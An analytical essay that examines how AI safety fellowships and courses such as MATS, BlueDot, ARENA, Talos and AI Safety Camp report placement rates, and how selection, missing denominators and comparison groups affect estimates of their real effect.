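Most of the placement claims are percentages, but they differ in nearly every other way. One comes from Talos Network, which prepares people for AI policy work in Europe through an eight-week reading group, a week in Brussels and, for its top fellows, a six-month paid placement.

| Programme | Claim | People behind the figure | Date of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
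| LASR Labs | 90% have gone on to work in AI safety or security | Not stated | Not stated |
| Talos Network | 70% moved into roles contributing to AI policy and safety | 58 of 83 | 2022 to 2025 |
| BlueDot | 25% land "impactful roles" | Not stated | Within six months of a course |
| Anthropic | Over 35% joined Anthropic full-time | Past cohorts, size not stated | Not stated |
| ARENA, summer 2026 | Six had confirmed full-time AI safety jobs | 6 of 26 | Last day of the programme |
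| ERA's *Alumni outcomes* | No rate, but 27 named alumni | Over 200 fellows | Not stated |

It would be a mistake to rank the programmes by these numbers. ARENA's figure looks poor beside LASR's, yet ARENA has published enough detail to show how far a placement rate can move with the definition. Its eighth programme ended in June 2026, and all 26 people who finished answered a survey on the last day. Their answers support any of these success rates:

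| Definition of success | Participants | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Got a confirmed AI safety job during the programme | 0 | 0% |
| Holds a confirmed AI safety job | 6 | 23% |
| Holds one or is in a hiring process | 12 | 46% |
| Any of those, or is applying | 20 | 77% |
| Any of those, or plans to apply | 25 | 96% |

The figure is zero because all six people with jobs had their offers before ARENA began. Hardly anyone finds a job during a five-week course, and ARENA volunteered this information, so this is not a criticism of the programme. At the end of its fifth programme, eight participants had offers, and ARENA explained that most of them already had the offer when they arrived and wanted to learn skills for the job. When a report leaves this out, readers tend to credit the programme. One reader of an earlier ARENA report congratulated the organisers on bringing four new people into the field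 and wondered how the four had completed a hiring process in four weeks.

Those six offers are also unusually direct evidence about C, the share of participants who would have entered the field anyway. Unless an offer depended on attending ARENA, C is at least 23%. If a follow-up in 2028 found 80% of the cohort working in AI safety, the training effect on entry could be at most 57 percentage points. The true maximum is probably lower, because eight of the 26 arrived from AI safety work or another fellowship, and many of the others presumably had decent prospects of entering the field too. ARENA selects for such people, since one of its two main admissions criteria is how likely an applicant is to pursue AI safety over general AI development.

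The Talos figure is unclear in a different way, because Talos does not say whether the 58 roles include placements that it pays for itself. It funds these placements at think tanks and public institutions, at about €20,000 for six months. The Centre for European Policy Studies, for example, is listed both as a placement host and as a place where alumni now work. Someone the centre hired on its own budget is a stronger success than someone whose salary Talos covers.

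LASR's phrase "gone on to work" could include a person who spent four months on a contract and then left the field. Some LASR alumni are doing AI safety research in PhD programmes, and it is unclear whether the 90% includes them. It can also be hard to classify work by subject. In *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (2024), three alumni who ticked the box for AI capabilities described their work. One was doing "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic" and another was at an incubator, helping start-ups meant to improve AI safety. A programme with looser criteria could have counted both as placements in the field.

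Anthropic's 35% has the clearest definition, since the company knows whom it employs. It understates how many fellows entered the field, because it leaves out those who went to work on safety elsewhere, whom Anthropic describes only as "many more fellows". It is also weak evidence about the effect of training. Anthropic selects the fellows and later decides which of them to hire, presumably looking for much the same qualities, so the two choices would probably agree fairly often even if the training had no effect.

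"Impactful roles" is the vaguest phrase, and a rough calculation suggests that it covers a lot. BlueDot has more than 10,000 alumni, so if a quarter of them had landed such roles, that would be 2,500 people. But in October 2026 BlueDot's Dewi Erwan put the number of people working full time on making AI go well at "something like two to three thousand", and not all of them are BlueDot alumni. Biosecurity jobs may explain some of the gap, because BlueDot teaches that too. The 25% may also come from recent graduates or survey respondents, or the roles may include part-time and unpaid work. Any of these would be reasonable to measure, but a prospective student cannot tell which one BlueDot measured.

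### Missing people and missing dates

Talos is the only programme in the table that gives a numerator and a denominator for its alumni as a whole. The denominator of 83 is slightly puzzling, because Talos Network describes an alumni network of over 100 professionals in the same appeal. It had counted 66 graduates in an earlier appeal, and the most likely explanation is that the programme was growing and left out people who had only just finished, which would be fair. But if all 100 had completed the fellowship and none of the missing 17 had found a suitable role, the rate would be 58% instead of 70%.

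The missing denominator matters for LASR Labs because its cohorts are small. Thomas-Walters counts 12 to 16 people in each, so one person changes a cohort's rate by six to eight percentage points. LASR's call for summer 2025 named employers of its alumni where later calls give a percentage. The calls for summer 2026 and winter 2027 both give 90%. LASR may have recounted and got the same answer, or it may have copied the sentence.

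Universities also have trouble keeping track of graduates, but some handle it better. Providence College's *Graduate First Destination Outcomes* reports that 98% of people who completed a graduate programme in 2024–25 were employed or studying. It also gives the "knowledge rate", the share of graduates whose outcome the college could verify, which was 192 of 294, or 65%. Readers can therefore calculate that the true figure would be 64% if all the missing graduates were neither employed nor studying. UW-Madison also reports a knowledge rate, which was 70% for its bachelor's graduates. About two-thirds of Providence's verified outcomes came from LinkedIn and similar sources, and a fellowship with 80 alumni could look them all up the same way in a day or two.

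ERA gives examples instead of percentages, and these are even harder to interpret. The 27 alumni it names are fewer than 14% of its fellows, and ERA chose them because they work at impressive places. When it decided to focus on AI, ERA pointed out that four of the six alumni stories it had highlighted involved continued work on AI safety, but it had picked those six itself. Such information also goes out of date quickly. ERA lists one alumna at the Centre for the Governance of AI, while her profile higher up the same page has her at Microsoft.

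Even a complete and current placement rate would not show whether fellows had displaced other candidates. Talos cites a 2025 survey by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in which employers ranked Talos as the second-best source of AI policy talent, and treats this as independent validation. The ranking is good evidence that employers like Talos alumni, but that might be because Talos trains people well or because it finds good people. One reader of the appeal said their biggest question was whether Talos fellows reduce the risk from AI by more than "the counterfactual hire" would. Thomas-Walters found nothing published on this by any of the 17 programmes. The closest thing she found was a note from 80,000 Hours that in 15 of its headhunting placements, the employer had not otherwise been considering the person it hired.

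### Alumni of several fellowships

Christopher Clay, who is outside the programmes, reviewed the LinkedIn profiles of 647 people who had attended at least one of nine fellowships, including MATS, GovAI, ERA and Talos. About 80% seemed to be working in AI safety. Clay asked readers to treat this figure as a rough indication, because it came from AI tools and quick personal judgements, without a formal definition of what counted. About 30 people, or 4.5%, worked at frontier labs but not on their safety teams.

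The dataset covers only people who list their fellowship on LinkedIn, which Clay estimated at a third to a half of all alumni. It includes 218 MATS alumni, while MATS claimed 446 at the time. People who have left the field have less reason to keep a fellowship on their profile, so the 80% figure is probably too high, for much the same reason that survey-based rates are.

Thomas-Walters dates Clay's work to January 2024, which must be a slip; January 2026 is much more likely. MATS's first four programmes, the only ones completed by January 2024, had about 157 alumni, so Clay could not have found 218 and thought that many more were missing. Readers also compared the 218 with MATS's total of 446, which MATS gave after its 2025 survey. The correction matters a little because Clay had asked for help estimating how many people would have entered the field without a fellowship, and Thomas-Walters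 noted that nobody seemed to have taken this up. People had probably had only months to do so, rather than two years.

Clay's most useful finding is that 139 of the 647 people in the dataset (21.5%) had done more than one fellowship. Of these, 80 had done another before the fellowship that put them in the dataset and 72 had done another after it, including 13 who did both. ERA fellows often went on to another programme (20.2%), while MATS fellows more often did one before (15.1%) than after (6.9%). The counts are not entirely consistent. Clay found nine people who had moved between GovAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, but recorded only four of the institute's 12 alumni as having done any other fellowship. The true share is probably higher than 21.5%, because people tend to leave less competitive programmes off their profiles.

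If each programme reports its own placements, the field's total counts some people more than once, because some attend more than one fellowship. Taking Clay's counts at face value, the 647 people attended fellowships at least 799 times (647 + 80 + 72). If 80% of them work in AI safety, that is about 518 people, but the programmes could together claim around 639 placements.

Credit for a job is difficult to divide between programmes, even in principle. Suppose that ARENA taught someone enough to get into MATS, that MATS got her a job, and that she would have given up if either had turned her down. Each programme then had an effect of one job, and the two effects add up to two jobs for one person. Now suppose that either programme alone would have been enough. Each then had an effect of zero, even though she needed at least one of them to get the job. These figures are correct for each programme,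 but the effect of one fellowship depends on which others exist, so a funder who adds up the effects of single programmes can get a total that is far too large or far too small.

### Starting from people already in the field

One way around this is to ask people already working in the field what brought them there. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, did this in 2020 and 2023, surveying people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or were fairly likely to, about what had shaped their careers. Respondents included staff at AI companies and at technical and policy organisations, along with some promising people early in their careers. In one question, it asked them to name their four most important influences in their own words, and some gave answers like "my partner".

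In 2023, 60% of respondents named at least one programme or organisation that Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team was funding. (Capacity building here means bringing more capable people into the field.) These were some of the answers from the 329 respondents:

| Influence | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective Altruism Global conferences | 38 | 12% |
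| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| SERI MATS | 6 | 2% |
| BlueDot's online AI safety course | 5 | 2% |

This is a fairer question than asking MATS alumni about MATS, because respondents must choose among all influences to fill the same four places. But Coefficient Giving acknowledges several biases. It recruited respondents ad hoc, partly through the organisations whose influence it wanted to measure. Respondents knew who was asking, which may have brought Coefficient Giving's grantees to mind. The answers mostly concern 2020 to 2022, and Coefficient Giving warns against treating them as current.

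The 60% is less impressive than it seems, because each person had four chances to name a grantee. If every answer had an independent one-in-five chance of being something the team funded, 59% of people would name at least one (1 − 0.8⁴). One answer in five would be unsurprising, since the team funded a large part of the field's infrastructure.

The survey measures the share of successful people who credit a programme, but a programme's effectiveness depends on the share of its participants that it made successful. More successful people can credit a large programme than a small one, even if the large one helped a smaller share of its participants. The table therefore doesn't show that university groups work much better than MATS.

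Suppose 1,000 people worked in the field at the time and the survey represented them well. Then about 249 would credit a university group and 18 would credit MATS. If the groups had reached 10,000 students and MATS had 100 alumni, those people would be 2.5% of the students and 18% of the alumni. About 14 times as many people in the field would credit university groups as would credit MATS, but a MATS fellow would be about seven times as likely as a group member to work in the field and credit the programme. These sizes are invented, but the real difference in size was large, since MATS had run only its first few cohorts by the end of 2022 and student groups had been meeting for years.

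Coefficient Giving could learn more from the same survey by also asking which programmes people had attended. Six mentions of MATS would be impressive if ten of the 329 respondents had attended it, but rather few if 60 had. The survey would still miss everyone who attended a programme and never entered the field, including anyone the programme discouraged.

In 2026 a member of Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team published a set of career stories to accompany the survey results. She admits that she cherry-picked them, but they illustrate how many things have to go right in one career. Hobbhahn, who says Apollo Research wouldn't exist without MATS, also credits a personal grant that removed his financial excuse for not working on AI safety, people in the Bay Area who encouraged him to start an organisation, and the donors who funded it. Kidd ranked seven influences on his path to running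 MATS, with a university effective altruism group first and the research phase of MATS last.

Catherine Brewer, one of the 27 alumni on ERA's page, now works at Coefficient Giving. She says she found 80,000 Hours before university, joined the effective altruism group at Oxford, argued about AI safety with friends there, and applied to ERA because someone in the group told her to. She then did the GovAI fellowship, which she found even more helpful. She thinks the Oxford group may have led her to take AI safety seriously about six months sooner. At least three other organisations can count her as a success as fairly as ERA can.

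## Tracking participants before and after

A before-and-after study compares what people were doing when they joined a programme with what they are doing a year or two later, and attributes some or all of the change to the programme. It takes little work, because the programme already has the application forms and can find most people's current jobs online. It also improves on a placement rate alone, which includes people who were already in the field when they joined.

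The simplest version of the design assumes that nothing else would have moved participants into the field. In the earlier notation, A is the share of participants in the field at follow-up and C is the share who would have been there without the programme. If B is the share who were in the field at entry, the change splits like this:

A − B = (A − C) + (C − B)

The first bracket is the training effect, and the second is the change that would have happened anyway. Crediting the programme with the whole change is correct only if C equals B, meaning the share in the field would have stayed the same without the programme.

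Comparing participants before and after a fellowship measures its effect only if they would not have changed without it. That is hard to believe about people who apply to study AI alignment, because most are already thinking about the field and many will apply for jobs and other programmes in the same year.

The field was also growing. Apollo Research and the British government's AI Safety Institute both started in 2023, so people looking for safety work in early 2024 could apply to employers that had not existed two years earlier. In a growing field, alumni are more likely to hold safety jobs at a later follow-up, and under the simple before-and-after design, all of those jobs count as effects of the programme.

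### BlueDot's 2022 alignment course

BlueDot used this design to study its 2022 alignment course. It offered places to 342 of about 450 applicants, at a cost of £440 per student. BlueDot judged from their CVs, LinkedIn profiles and stated career plans that 18 of the 342 (5%) were already working on AI safety. In January 2024 it surveyed the alumni and searched their LinkedIn pages, websites and blogs for signs of safety work. It found 123 people working roughly full-time on AI safety, which it reports as 37%, though 123 of 342 is 36%.

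This study is much easier to interpret than BlueDot's later claim that 25% of graduates land impactful roles, because it gives a denominator and BlueDot looked for everyone, including people who ignored the survey. But the denominator is the 123 people offered a place, and BlueDot admits that in 2022 it didn't know who was doing the readings or attending each session. Some of the 123 may have barely taken the course.

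The raw change is 105 people, or 31 percentage points. BlueDot did not claim that the course had brought all of them into the field. It went back to their applications and divided them into two groups:

- Twenty had expressed no interest in an AI safety career. They either planned to do something else or had no career plans. BlueDot believes that most of them would not be in AI safety without the course.
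- Eighty-five had wanted to work in AI safety and had tentative plans for getting there. BlueDot says the course accelerated them, helping them find good roles sooner and do more in those roles.

This is a crude correction for selection, but it makes a big difference. Even if the course deserves credit for all 20, its effect on entry was 6 percentage points, less than a fifth of the raw change. The cost per additional person in the field rises from about £1,400 to about £7,500. (BlueDot's conclusion does credit the course with all 20, although earlier in the same study it said "most".)

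The correction assumes that people who planned to enter the field would have done so without the course, and that people who had no such plan would not. Both assumptions have exceptions. Many people intend to change career and never do, so the course may have been decisive for some of the 85. The 20 had chosen to apply for a course on AI alignment, so they presumably had some interest in the subject already, and some of them might have moved into AI safety after ChatGPT came out in November 2022 even if they had not taken a course.

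Applicants who wanted a place also had a reason to exaggerate their interest in the field. The 20 who did not claim an interest are therefore more convincing, since claiming one might have helped them. Some of the 85 may have written their plans mainly for the application, so it is less certain that they would have entered the field anyway.

BlueDot doesn't report how many of the 342 had said they wanted to work in AI safety, though it could get that number from the same application forms. The number would have helped a lot. If 90 had said so and 85 of them went on to work in the field, then people with plans nearly always succeeded, and most would probably have done so without the course. If 250 had said so, only about a third succeeded, and many of those who did may have needed the course.

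The acceleration claim is weaker than the count of 20. It rests on alumni's survey answers, and BlueDot gives neither the response rate nor an estimate of the months saved. I would be surprised if an introductory course saved nobody any time, but we can't tell from this study whether it saved them two weeks or two years.

### AI Safety Camp

The outside assessment that AI Safety Camp commissioned also estimates the cost of each new researcher. Holton and Yagudin of Arb Research published it in early 2024, and the camp's organisers paid $10,000 for it. Yagudin and Arb's other director, Gavin Leech, had both attended the camp. Holton investigated independently, but Yagudin, Leech and the organisers could comment on the report before it came out.

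Holton surveyed participants from every camp and got 24 replies, about 10% of the total. To get around the low response, Arb also researched the careers of 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, all of which ran online. The aim was to find people who had become researchers because of the camp, and the count went in two steps:

1. Twenty-one of the 101 (20.8%) had no publications before the camp and at least one on AI or AI safety afterwards, leaving out their camp project and anything that followed from it.
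2. Holton then removed people who already had research experience in AI or a related field. That left eight (7.9%) who had plausibly changed course because of the camp.

The survey gave figures on either side of this. Four of the 24 respondents (16.7%) called the camp pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, and another eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already going. If no nonrespondents had an experience like the four's, the share drops to 1.6% of all 249 participants. Holton settled on 5 to 10%, with 70% confidence. That seems a little too confident, since with eight cases in 101, the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 15% by chance alone.

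Holton had expected to find that almost everyone was already heading into the field, and was surprised by how many clear exceptions there were. One was Fabien Roger, who was at Redwood Research by the time of the report. Another was Leech, whom the report presents as typical of the researchers who called the camp pivotal. This example is more awkward because Leech co-founded the firm that wrote the report.

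Holton and Yagudin acknowledge the main problem with the estimate. The camp attracts people already interested in AI safety, so someone whose research seems to take off afterwards "may not have needed AISC". Removing experienced researchers does not solve this, because a student who has wanted to work on alignment for years and publishes a first paper at 24 passes both steps.

BlueDot's correction depends on what people planned, so it would treat that student differently. It would count the student as already heading into safety work and give the course no credit for their entry. The two rules also give different results for a machine learning researcher who had never considered safety work before attending. BlueDot would credit the programme, while Holton's second step would remove the researcher from the count.

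Despite this, the two studies have similar results. BlueDot's raw change of 31 points shrinks to 6 at most, and the camp's 21% shrinks to 8%. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but each figure depends on a guess about who would have entered anyway. Both programmes also took many beginners, so neither figure is much of a guide to a programme like MATS, whose fellows are usually further along when they apply.

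The cost per researcher is even less certain. The organisers had proposed budgets of $60,000 to $300,000 a year for roughly 100 participants. If the programme produced 5 to 10 new researchers a year, each could cost from $6,000 to $60,000. The report's headline range of $12,000 to $30,000 is narrower because it pairs the small budget with the low success rate and the large budget with the high one.

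Holton compared the camp with grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that pays some people to build their skills in AI safety. These grants averaged $53,000 a year. Even if every grant produced a researcher who would not otherwise have joined the field, the camp would look similar or cheaper. But a grant covers someone's living costs, while most camp participants support themselves, so the camp's budget leaves out part of its real cost.

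Ryan Kidd of MATS raised several objections in the comments. One was that it is misleading to compare the cost per researcher of a camp that interests people in research with that of a fellowship that turns them into competent researchers, because both stages are necessary. Holton agreed. Kidd also thought the report should have counted the people who learned to lead research projects by mentoring at the camp, since good research leads are scarce.

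Kidd's more fundamental point was that MATS mostly accelerates people who might have entered the field anyway. Without MATS, Kidd wrote, junior researchers would apply for funding, move to a research hub and hope that a mentor answered their emails. People in that position are arguably in the field already, so Holton's method would give MATS no credit for them, even if the programme saved them a year of looking for a mentor. One of the camp's organisers accepted this account of MATS but said it was "very much not" the right counterfactual for the camp.

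Other readers doubted that the result applied to every camp. An alumnus said the main benefit had been encouragement and reassurance, and guessed that this works 20 times better in person. Holton's main estimate, however, comes only from online camps.

### What a comparison group adds

ML4Good runs free bootcamps, each for about 20 people who want to start a career in AI safety or move into it from another field. Applicants agree to complete surveys after the bootcamp, which should reduce non-response. For their 2026 impact assessment, the organisers chose their outcome measures before surveying alumni, which makes it harder to pick a flattering definition of success afterwards. But they had not chosen the measures before the bootcamps ran, and a programme that waits that long may not have recorded the same measures at entry.

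None of this reveals what alumni would have done without the bootcamp. The comparison group that ML4Good hopes to add would help, but one group of 20 would be too small to show much. If 50% of attenders and 30% of 20 similar non-attenders entered the field, the margin of error on the 20-point difference would be about 30 points.

With a large enough comparison group, a programme can use a method called difference-in-differences. It measures the change among participants, measures the change among similar people over the same period, and subtracts the second from the first. BlueDot, for example, turned down about 108 applicants in 2022 and could have looked them up in 2024. The figures for them in this table are invented:

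| Group | In the field at application | In the field two years later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offered a place | 5% | 36% | +31 points |
| Turned down (invented) | 4% | 24% | +20 points |
| Difference | 1 point | 12 points | 11 points |

On these numbers, 20 points of the 31-point increase would have happened anyway, and the course raised entry by 11 points. The comparison group controls for anything that affected both groups equally, such as new employers or the excitement about ChatGPT.

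The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the programme, even if they started at different levels. If the people BlueDot accepted were more able or more determined than those it turned down, they might have gained 25 points without the course instead of 20. The true effect would then be 6 points, but the method would still give 11.

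Subtracting starting levels cannot remove differences in people's prospects. This is a serious weakness for fellowships in particular, because admissions panels choose people for what they are likely to do next. Hardly anyone is in the field when they apply, so the subtraction changes very little. In the table, it reduces a simple 12-point gap at follow-up to 11.

### A study of conference attendees

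Fodor and Tidmarsh published a study of this kind in 2024, but about a conference rather than a fellowship. EAGx conferences are local gatherings for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many people in AI safety came from it. Fodor and Tidmarsh were on the committee for the 2023 Australian conference. They surveyed attendees shortly before it and again six months later, asking about things like donations, friends in the movement and job applications. They avoided asking attendees how the conference had affected them.

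The comparison group came mainly from the conference's mailing list, Facebook groups and personal invitations, and was a poor match for the attendees. Before the conference, attendees had been to more of the movement's events in the past six months (5.7 versus 3.1) and had more friends in the movement (12.9 versus 4.9), but had donated much less (A$839 versus A$2,430). Fodor and Tidmarsh suspect that the attendees were younger and more often students, but they did not ask anyone's age.

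Neither group changed much. Of the 20 numerical measures, only donations showed a statistically significant difference. Attendees gave A$43 more than before and non-attendees gave A$1,263 less, so the conference appeared to raise donations by A$1,306 per person (p = 0.004).

Fodor and Tidmarsh don't believe this result, and they are surely right. Australia's financial year ends in June, when some people make their donations for the whole year. The first survey asked about the previous six months, which included June, while the second did not cover June. A few large annual donors in the comparison group therefore seemed to stop giving. Without them, the difference falls to A$341 and is no longer significant. The two groups had different giving habits, so their trends were not parallel, and donations timed to the tax deadline showed up as an effect of the conference.

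The lack of change on the other measures is more interesting, because attendees usually say these conferences matter to them. But only 78 people completed both surveys, 38 of them attendees. One reader calculated that a study this size had about a 23% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 points on the attitude and behaviour scales, the result if a fifth of attendees moved up one step. The study would have needed about 200 people in each group to have a reasonable chance of detecting it.

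The average could also hide a few large effects. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the conferences, thinks much of their value comes from a handful of people who find a new job or collaborator. If one attendee in ten did so, the study would have included about four such people, and most of its questions would not have measured what happened to them. The same problem would affect a study of fellowships if a few fellows account for most of the impact.

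Readers also questioned more generally whether the trends were parallel. People may be most likely to attend a conference in a year when they are unusually involved in the movement, and such people tend to become less involved afterwards (regression to the mean). If attendees would otherwise have become less involved, then no change in their involvement could mean that the conference had worked. One of the authors replied that this was the biggest issue with the analysis.

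For fellowships, the bias is probably in the opposite direction. Conference-goers may be at a peak, but most applicants to an alignment fellowship are on their way into the field, and those the programme accepts may be moving fastest. A difference-in-differences study comparing fellows with people from a mailing list would therefore tend to overstate the programme's effect.

Fodor and Tidmarsh contacted some people who were accepted to the conference but did not go. These people would have made a much better comparison group, since they had applied and met the same standard, but there were too few to analyse separately. A fellowship could also follow up people who turned down a place, but it would need to know why they declined. Someone who declined because a safety organisation had just hired them is weak evidence of what the fellows would have done without the fellowship.

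## What MATS admissions data show about selection

BlueDot and AI Safety Camp had to guess which of their participants were already on the way into the field. Admissions records might improve that guess, because they show how the people a programme chose differed from those it turned down. A detailed online analysis of MATS's records, dated 10 May 2026, covers the sixth to tenth cohorts (summer 2024 to summer 2026) in 31 short reports. The 2025 alumni survey figures discussed earlier come from one of these reports.

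The analysis has no listed author, and MATS does not appear to have announced or acknowledged it. MATS (2026) almost certainly produced it, since it uses individual application files and mentors' evaluations of fellows, and recommends changes to the next round of admissions. An AI system may have done much of the work, because MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* cites a file called CLAUDE.md, the usual name for the instructions people give to Anthropic's coding agent.

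The samples are small and some of the figures disagree. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* gives sample sizes of 57, 67 and 55 fellows for its three cohorts, while the summary in MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* gives 37, 58 and 55. Both state that applications explain less than 25% of the variation, but also report results of 34% and 26%. The 25% figure may be left over from an earlier study of the eighth cohort. Another report gives the top tenth of applicants a 60–70% chance of being picked by a mentor. This is impossible because its table shows that mentors picked only 29% of the top fifth, so they could have picked at most about 58% of the top tenth. The tables are probably more reliable than the conclusions below them.

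### How MATS chose its summer 2026 fellows

MATS calls a mentor, or a group of mentors who recruit together, a stream. Streams used to review their own applicants. For summer 2026, MATS reviewed everyone centrally first, in three stages:

1. Applicants described their background and chose research tracks. A language model screened out people who clearly fell short.
2. A language model scored the remaining applications against a rubric. In the empirical track, which 1,683 people chose, MATS combined the scores into a single composite.
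3. Applicants who got through chose particular streams, and each stream ranked the people it wanted.

MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the numbers:

| Stage | Applicants | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the last stage | 804 | 36.5% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 8.6% |
| Offered a place | 126 | 5.7% |
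| Waitlisted | 63 | 2.9% |

Elsewhere, MATS says about 600 people reached the last stage. The 804 figure may include people who reached that stage without a high enough composite score.

The composite runs from 0 to 4:

Composite = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

The technical execution score is 50% machine learning engineering, 30% software engineering and 20% mathematics. MATS multiplies the research score by 1 if the applicant's experience is directly relevant to their chosen streams, by 0.85 if it is in a neighbouring area, and by 0.60 if it is distant. A perfect 4 for research in a distant subject therefore becomes 2.4, slightly less than a 2.5 for directly relevant work. This rule favours people who are already close to AI safety research, who are presumably more likely to enter the field without MATS.

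An acceptance rate of 5.7% allows for a large selection effect but doesn't show that there is one. If MATS had chosen the 126 people at random, the acceptance rate would have been the same and the selection effect would have been about zero. The selection effect depends on whether the people MATS chose had better prospects than the people it didn't choose.

### Whom the mentors picked

MATS uses the AUC (area under the curve) to measure how well the composite predicts mentors' choices. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen applicant whom at least one stream ranked has a higher composite score than a randomly chosen applicant whom no stream ranked. It is 0.5 if the composite predicts no better than chance and 1 if every ranked applicant scores higher than every unranked one.

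Across the whole empirical track, the AUC was 0.82. This figure is partly circular, because MATS used the composite to decide whose applications the streams would see. Among people who reached the last stage, the AUC was 0.68, which means that in about two out of three pairs of one ranked and one unranked applicant, the ranked applicant had the higher composite. The composite clearly predicts mentors' choices to some extent, but mentors passed over many people who had higher scores than people they chose.

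Streams ranked 29% of the applicants whose composite scores were in the top fifth of the whole pool, compared with 1% of those in the bottom fifth. Fellows therefore arrive with much stronger research and technical records than the average applicant.

It is less clear that MATS selects for commitment to AI safety, which may matter more for whether someone enters the field. MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* found that the number of AI safety activities an applicant had taken part in did not improve predictions of who would be ranked, and that the length of their involvement barely did. But among types of reference, one from someone at an AI safety organisation was most strongly associated with being picked. An applicant with such a reference already has a contact in the field and may not need MATS to get one.

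About 26% of the applicants had applied to MATS before. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that streams ranked 15.2% of them, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants. MATS thinks this is mostly because returning applicants do better in the early stages, and says the gap "narrows substantially" in the last one. The ratio falls from 2.4 overall to 1.8 in the last stage, but the gap in percentage points grows from 9 to 11. Returning and first-time applicants who reached that stage had almost the same average composite score (2.51 and 2.44), so mentors evidently saw something in the returning applicants that the score didn't reflect.

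Of the 188 ranked applicants whose history is known, 86 had applied before. Most of them had presumably been rejected the first time, so many rejected applicants stay interested in the field and are strong candidates a cohort or more later. Some may have improved a lot in the meantime without MATS. These figures count against the idea that most people MATS rejects give up, but they don't show how many would have found safety jobs without ever being admitted.

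### Applications and mentors' ratings

Mentors rate their fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety, and alignment with the programme's mission. MATS averages the four ratings and tests how well features of the original applications predicted that average. It reports R², the share of the variation in average ratings that these features account for. An R² of 0 means the features do not help predict the ratings, and 1 means they predict every rating exactly.

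| Cohort | Fellows | Variation explained (R²) | Rough correction for overfitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 57 | 8% | 0% |
| 8 | 67 | 34% | 23% |
| 9 | 55 | 26% | 12% |

The last column is a rough calculation from MATS's figures. A model with many features and few people will explain some of the variation by chance. MATS's description suggests five features for the seventh cohort and nine for the other two. If so, random numbers in place of real applications would have explained about 9%, 14% and 17% of the variation on average. The seventh cohort's 8% is no better than chance. The other two results are better than chance, but only slightly for the ninth.

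Human judgement seems to have been the most useful part of the application review. MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* reports that reviewers' scores for research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation explained 16% of the variation in the eighth cohort and 18% in the ninth. A language model's count of the skills on each CV explained 5% and 6%, about what chance alone would produce.

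CodeSignal, a commercial coding test, did particularly badly. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares its ability to predict admission with its ability to predict performance:

| Cohort | AUC for admission | Correlation with mentors' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.71 | −0.11 |
| 8 | 0.70 | −0.18 |
| 9 | 0.78 | +0.02 |

People with high test scores were much more likely to get in, but once in, they got no better ratings than other fellows. MATS recommends giving the test less weight or dropping it. That may be right, but each correlation between scores and ratings comes from only 57 to 71 fellows. All of them had passed the rest of the admissions process, so MATS cannot tell how people with very low scores would have done.

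The composite also showed little correlation with an outside measure. Anthropic and OpenAI designed a five-hour research engineering exercise for applicants to their joint stream, independently of MATS's rubric. Among the 87 applicants who completed it, MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* found a correlation of 0.05 between the composite and the exercise score. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.17 to 0.26, so a modest relationship is still possible.

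### Range restriction

MATS has ratings only for people it admitted. A correlation gets weaker when it is measured only among people already selected on the predictor, which is called range restriction. Selection could therefore help explain the alumni's success even if applications don't predict who does well among those admitted.

Suppose 1,000 people apply to a programme and reviewers score them from 1 to 10, with 100 people at each score. Each person's chance of entering the field without the programme is 8% times their score, so it ranges from 8% to 80%. The programme admits the 200 people who scored 9 or 10 but doesn't change their chances of entering the field.

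| Group | Enter the field | Variation in entry explained by the score |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 applicants | 44% | 21% |
| The 200 admitted | 76% | Under 1% |
| The 800 rejected | 36% | 15% |

In the notation used earlier, C is 76% for the fellows and R is 36% for the rejected applicants. The training effect is zero, so selection produced the whole 40-point gap. But an evaluator who looked only at the fellows would find the score almost useless, because 72% of those who scored nine and 80% of those who scored ten entered the field.

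There is a standard formula for the loss of correlation when a programme selects on a single score:

r(admitted) = r × u ÷ √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Here r is the correlation in the whole pool, and u is the spread of scores among admitted people divided by the spread in the whole pool. If scores follow a bell curve and a programme takes the top 5.7%, u is about 0.38. A strong correlation of 0.6 in the pool then falls to about 0.27 among those admitted, and R² falls from 36% to 7%. The admitted group would still be expected to perform much better than the rejected group, by about 1.3 standard deviations.

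MATS doesn't select this strictly on any one score, so the range of scores among its fellows has narrowed less than in this calculation. But selecting on several qualities also weakens correlations in a different way. An applicant with a mediocre CodeSignal result usually needs another strength to get in, such as years of thinking about alignment, while a brilliant coder can get in with less. So among fellows, better coders tend to know less about the field, even if coding ability and knowledge are unrelated among applicants. The eighth cohort fits this explanation fairly well. Fellows with better CodeSignal scores got lower ratings for AI safety knowledge and for alignment with the mission, with correlations of −0.33 for both. The pattern largely disappeared in the ninth cohort, so it may have been chance.

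Medical schools have found similarly weak predictions with much larger samples. Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues (2025), in *Admissions to MD-PhD programs*, examined records for 4,659 alumni of 80 programmes that train doctors to do research. None of the application data they tested, including grades, admission test scores and time spent working before medical school, predicted a research career, alone or in combination. They also studied 593 students at two universities, using the admissions committee's overall score, which was based on the whole application and an interview. The score didn't help to predict who would drop out or where graduates would work.

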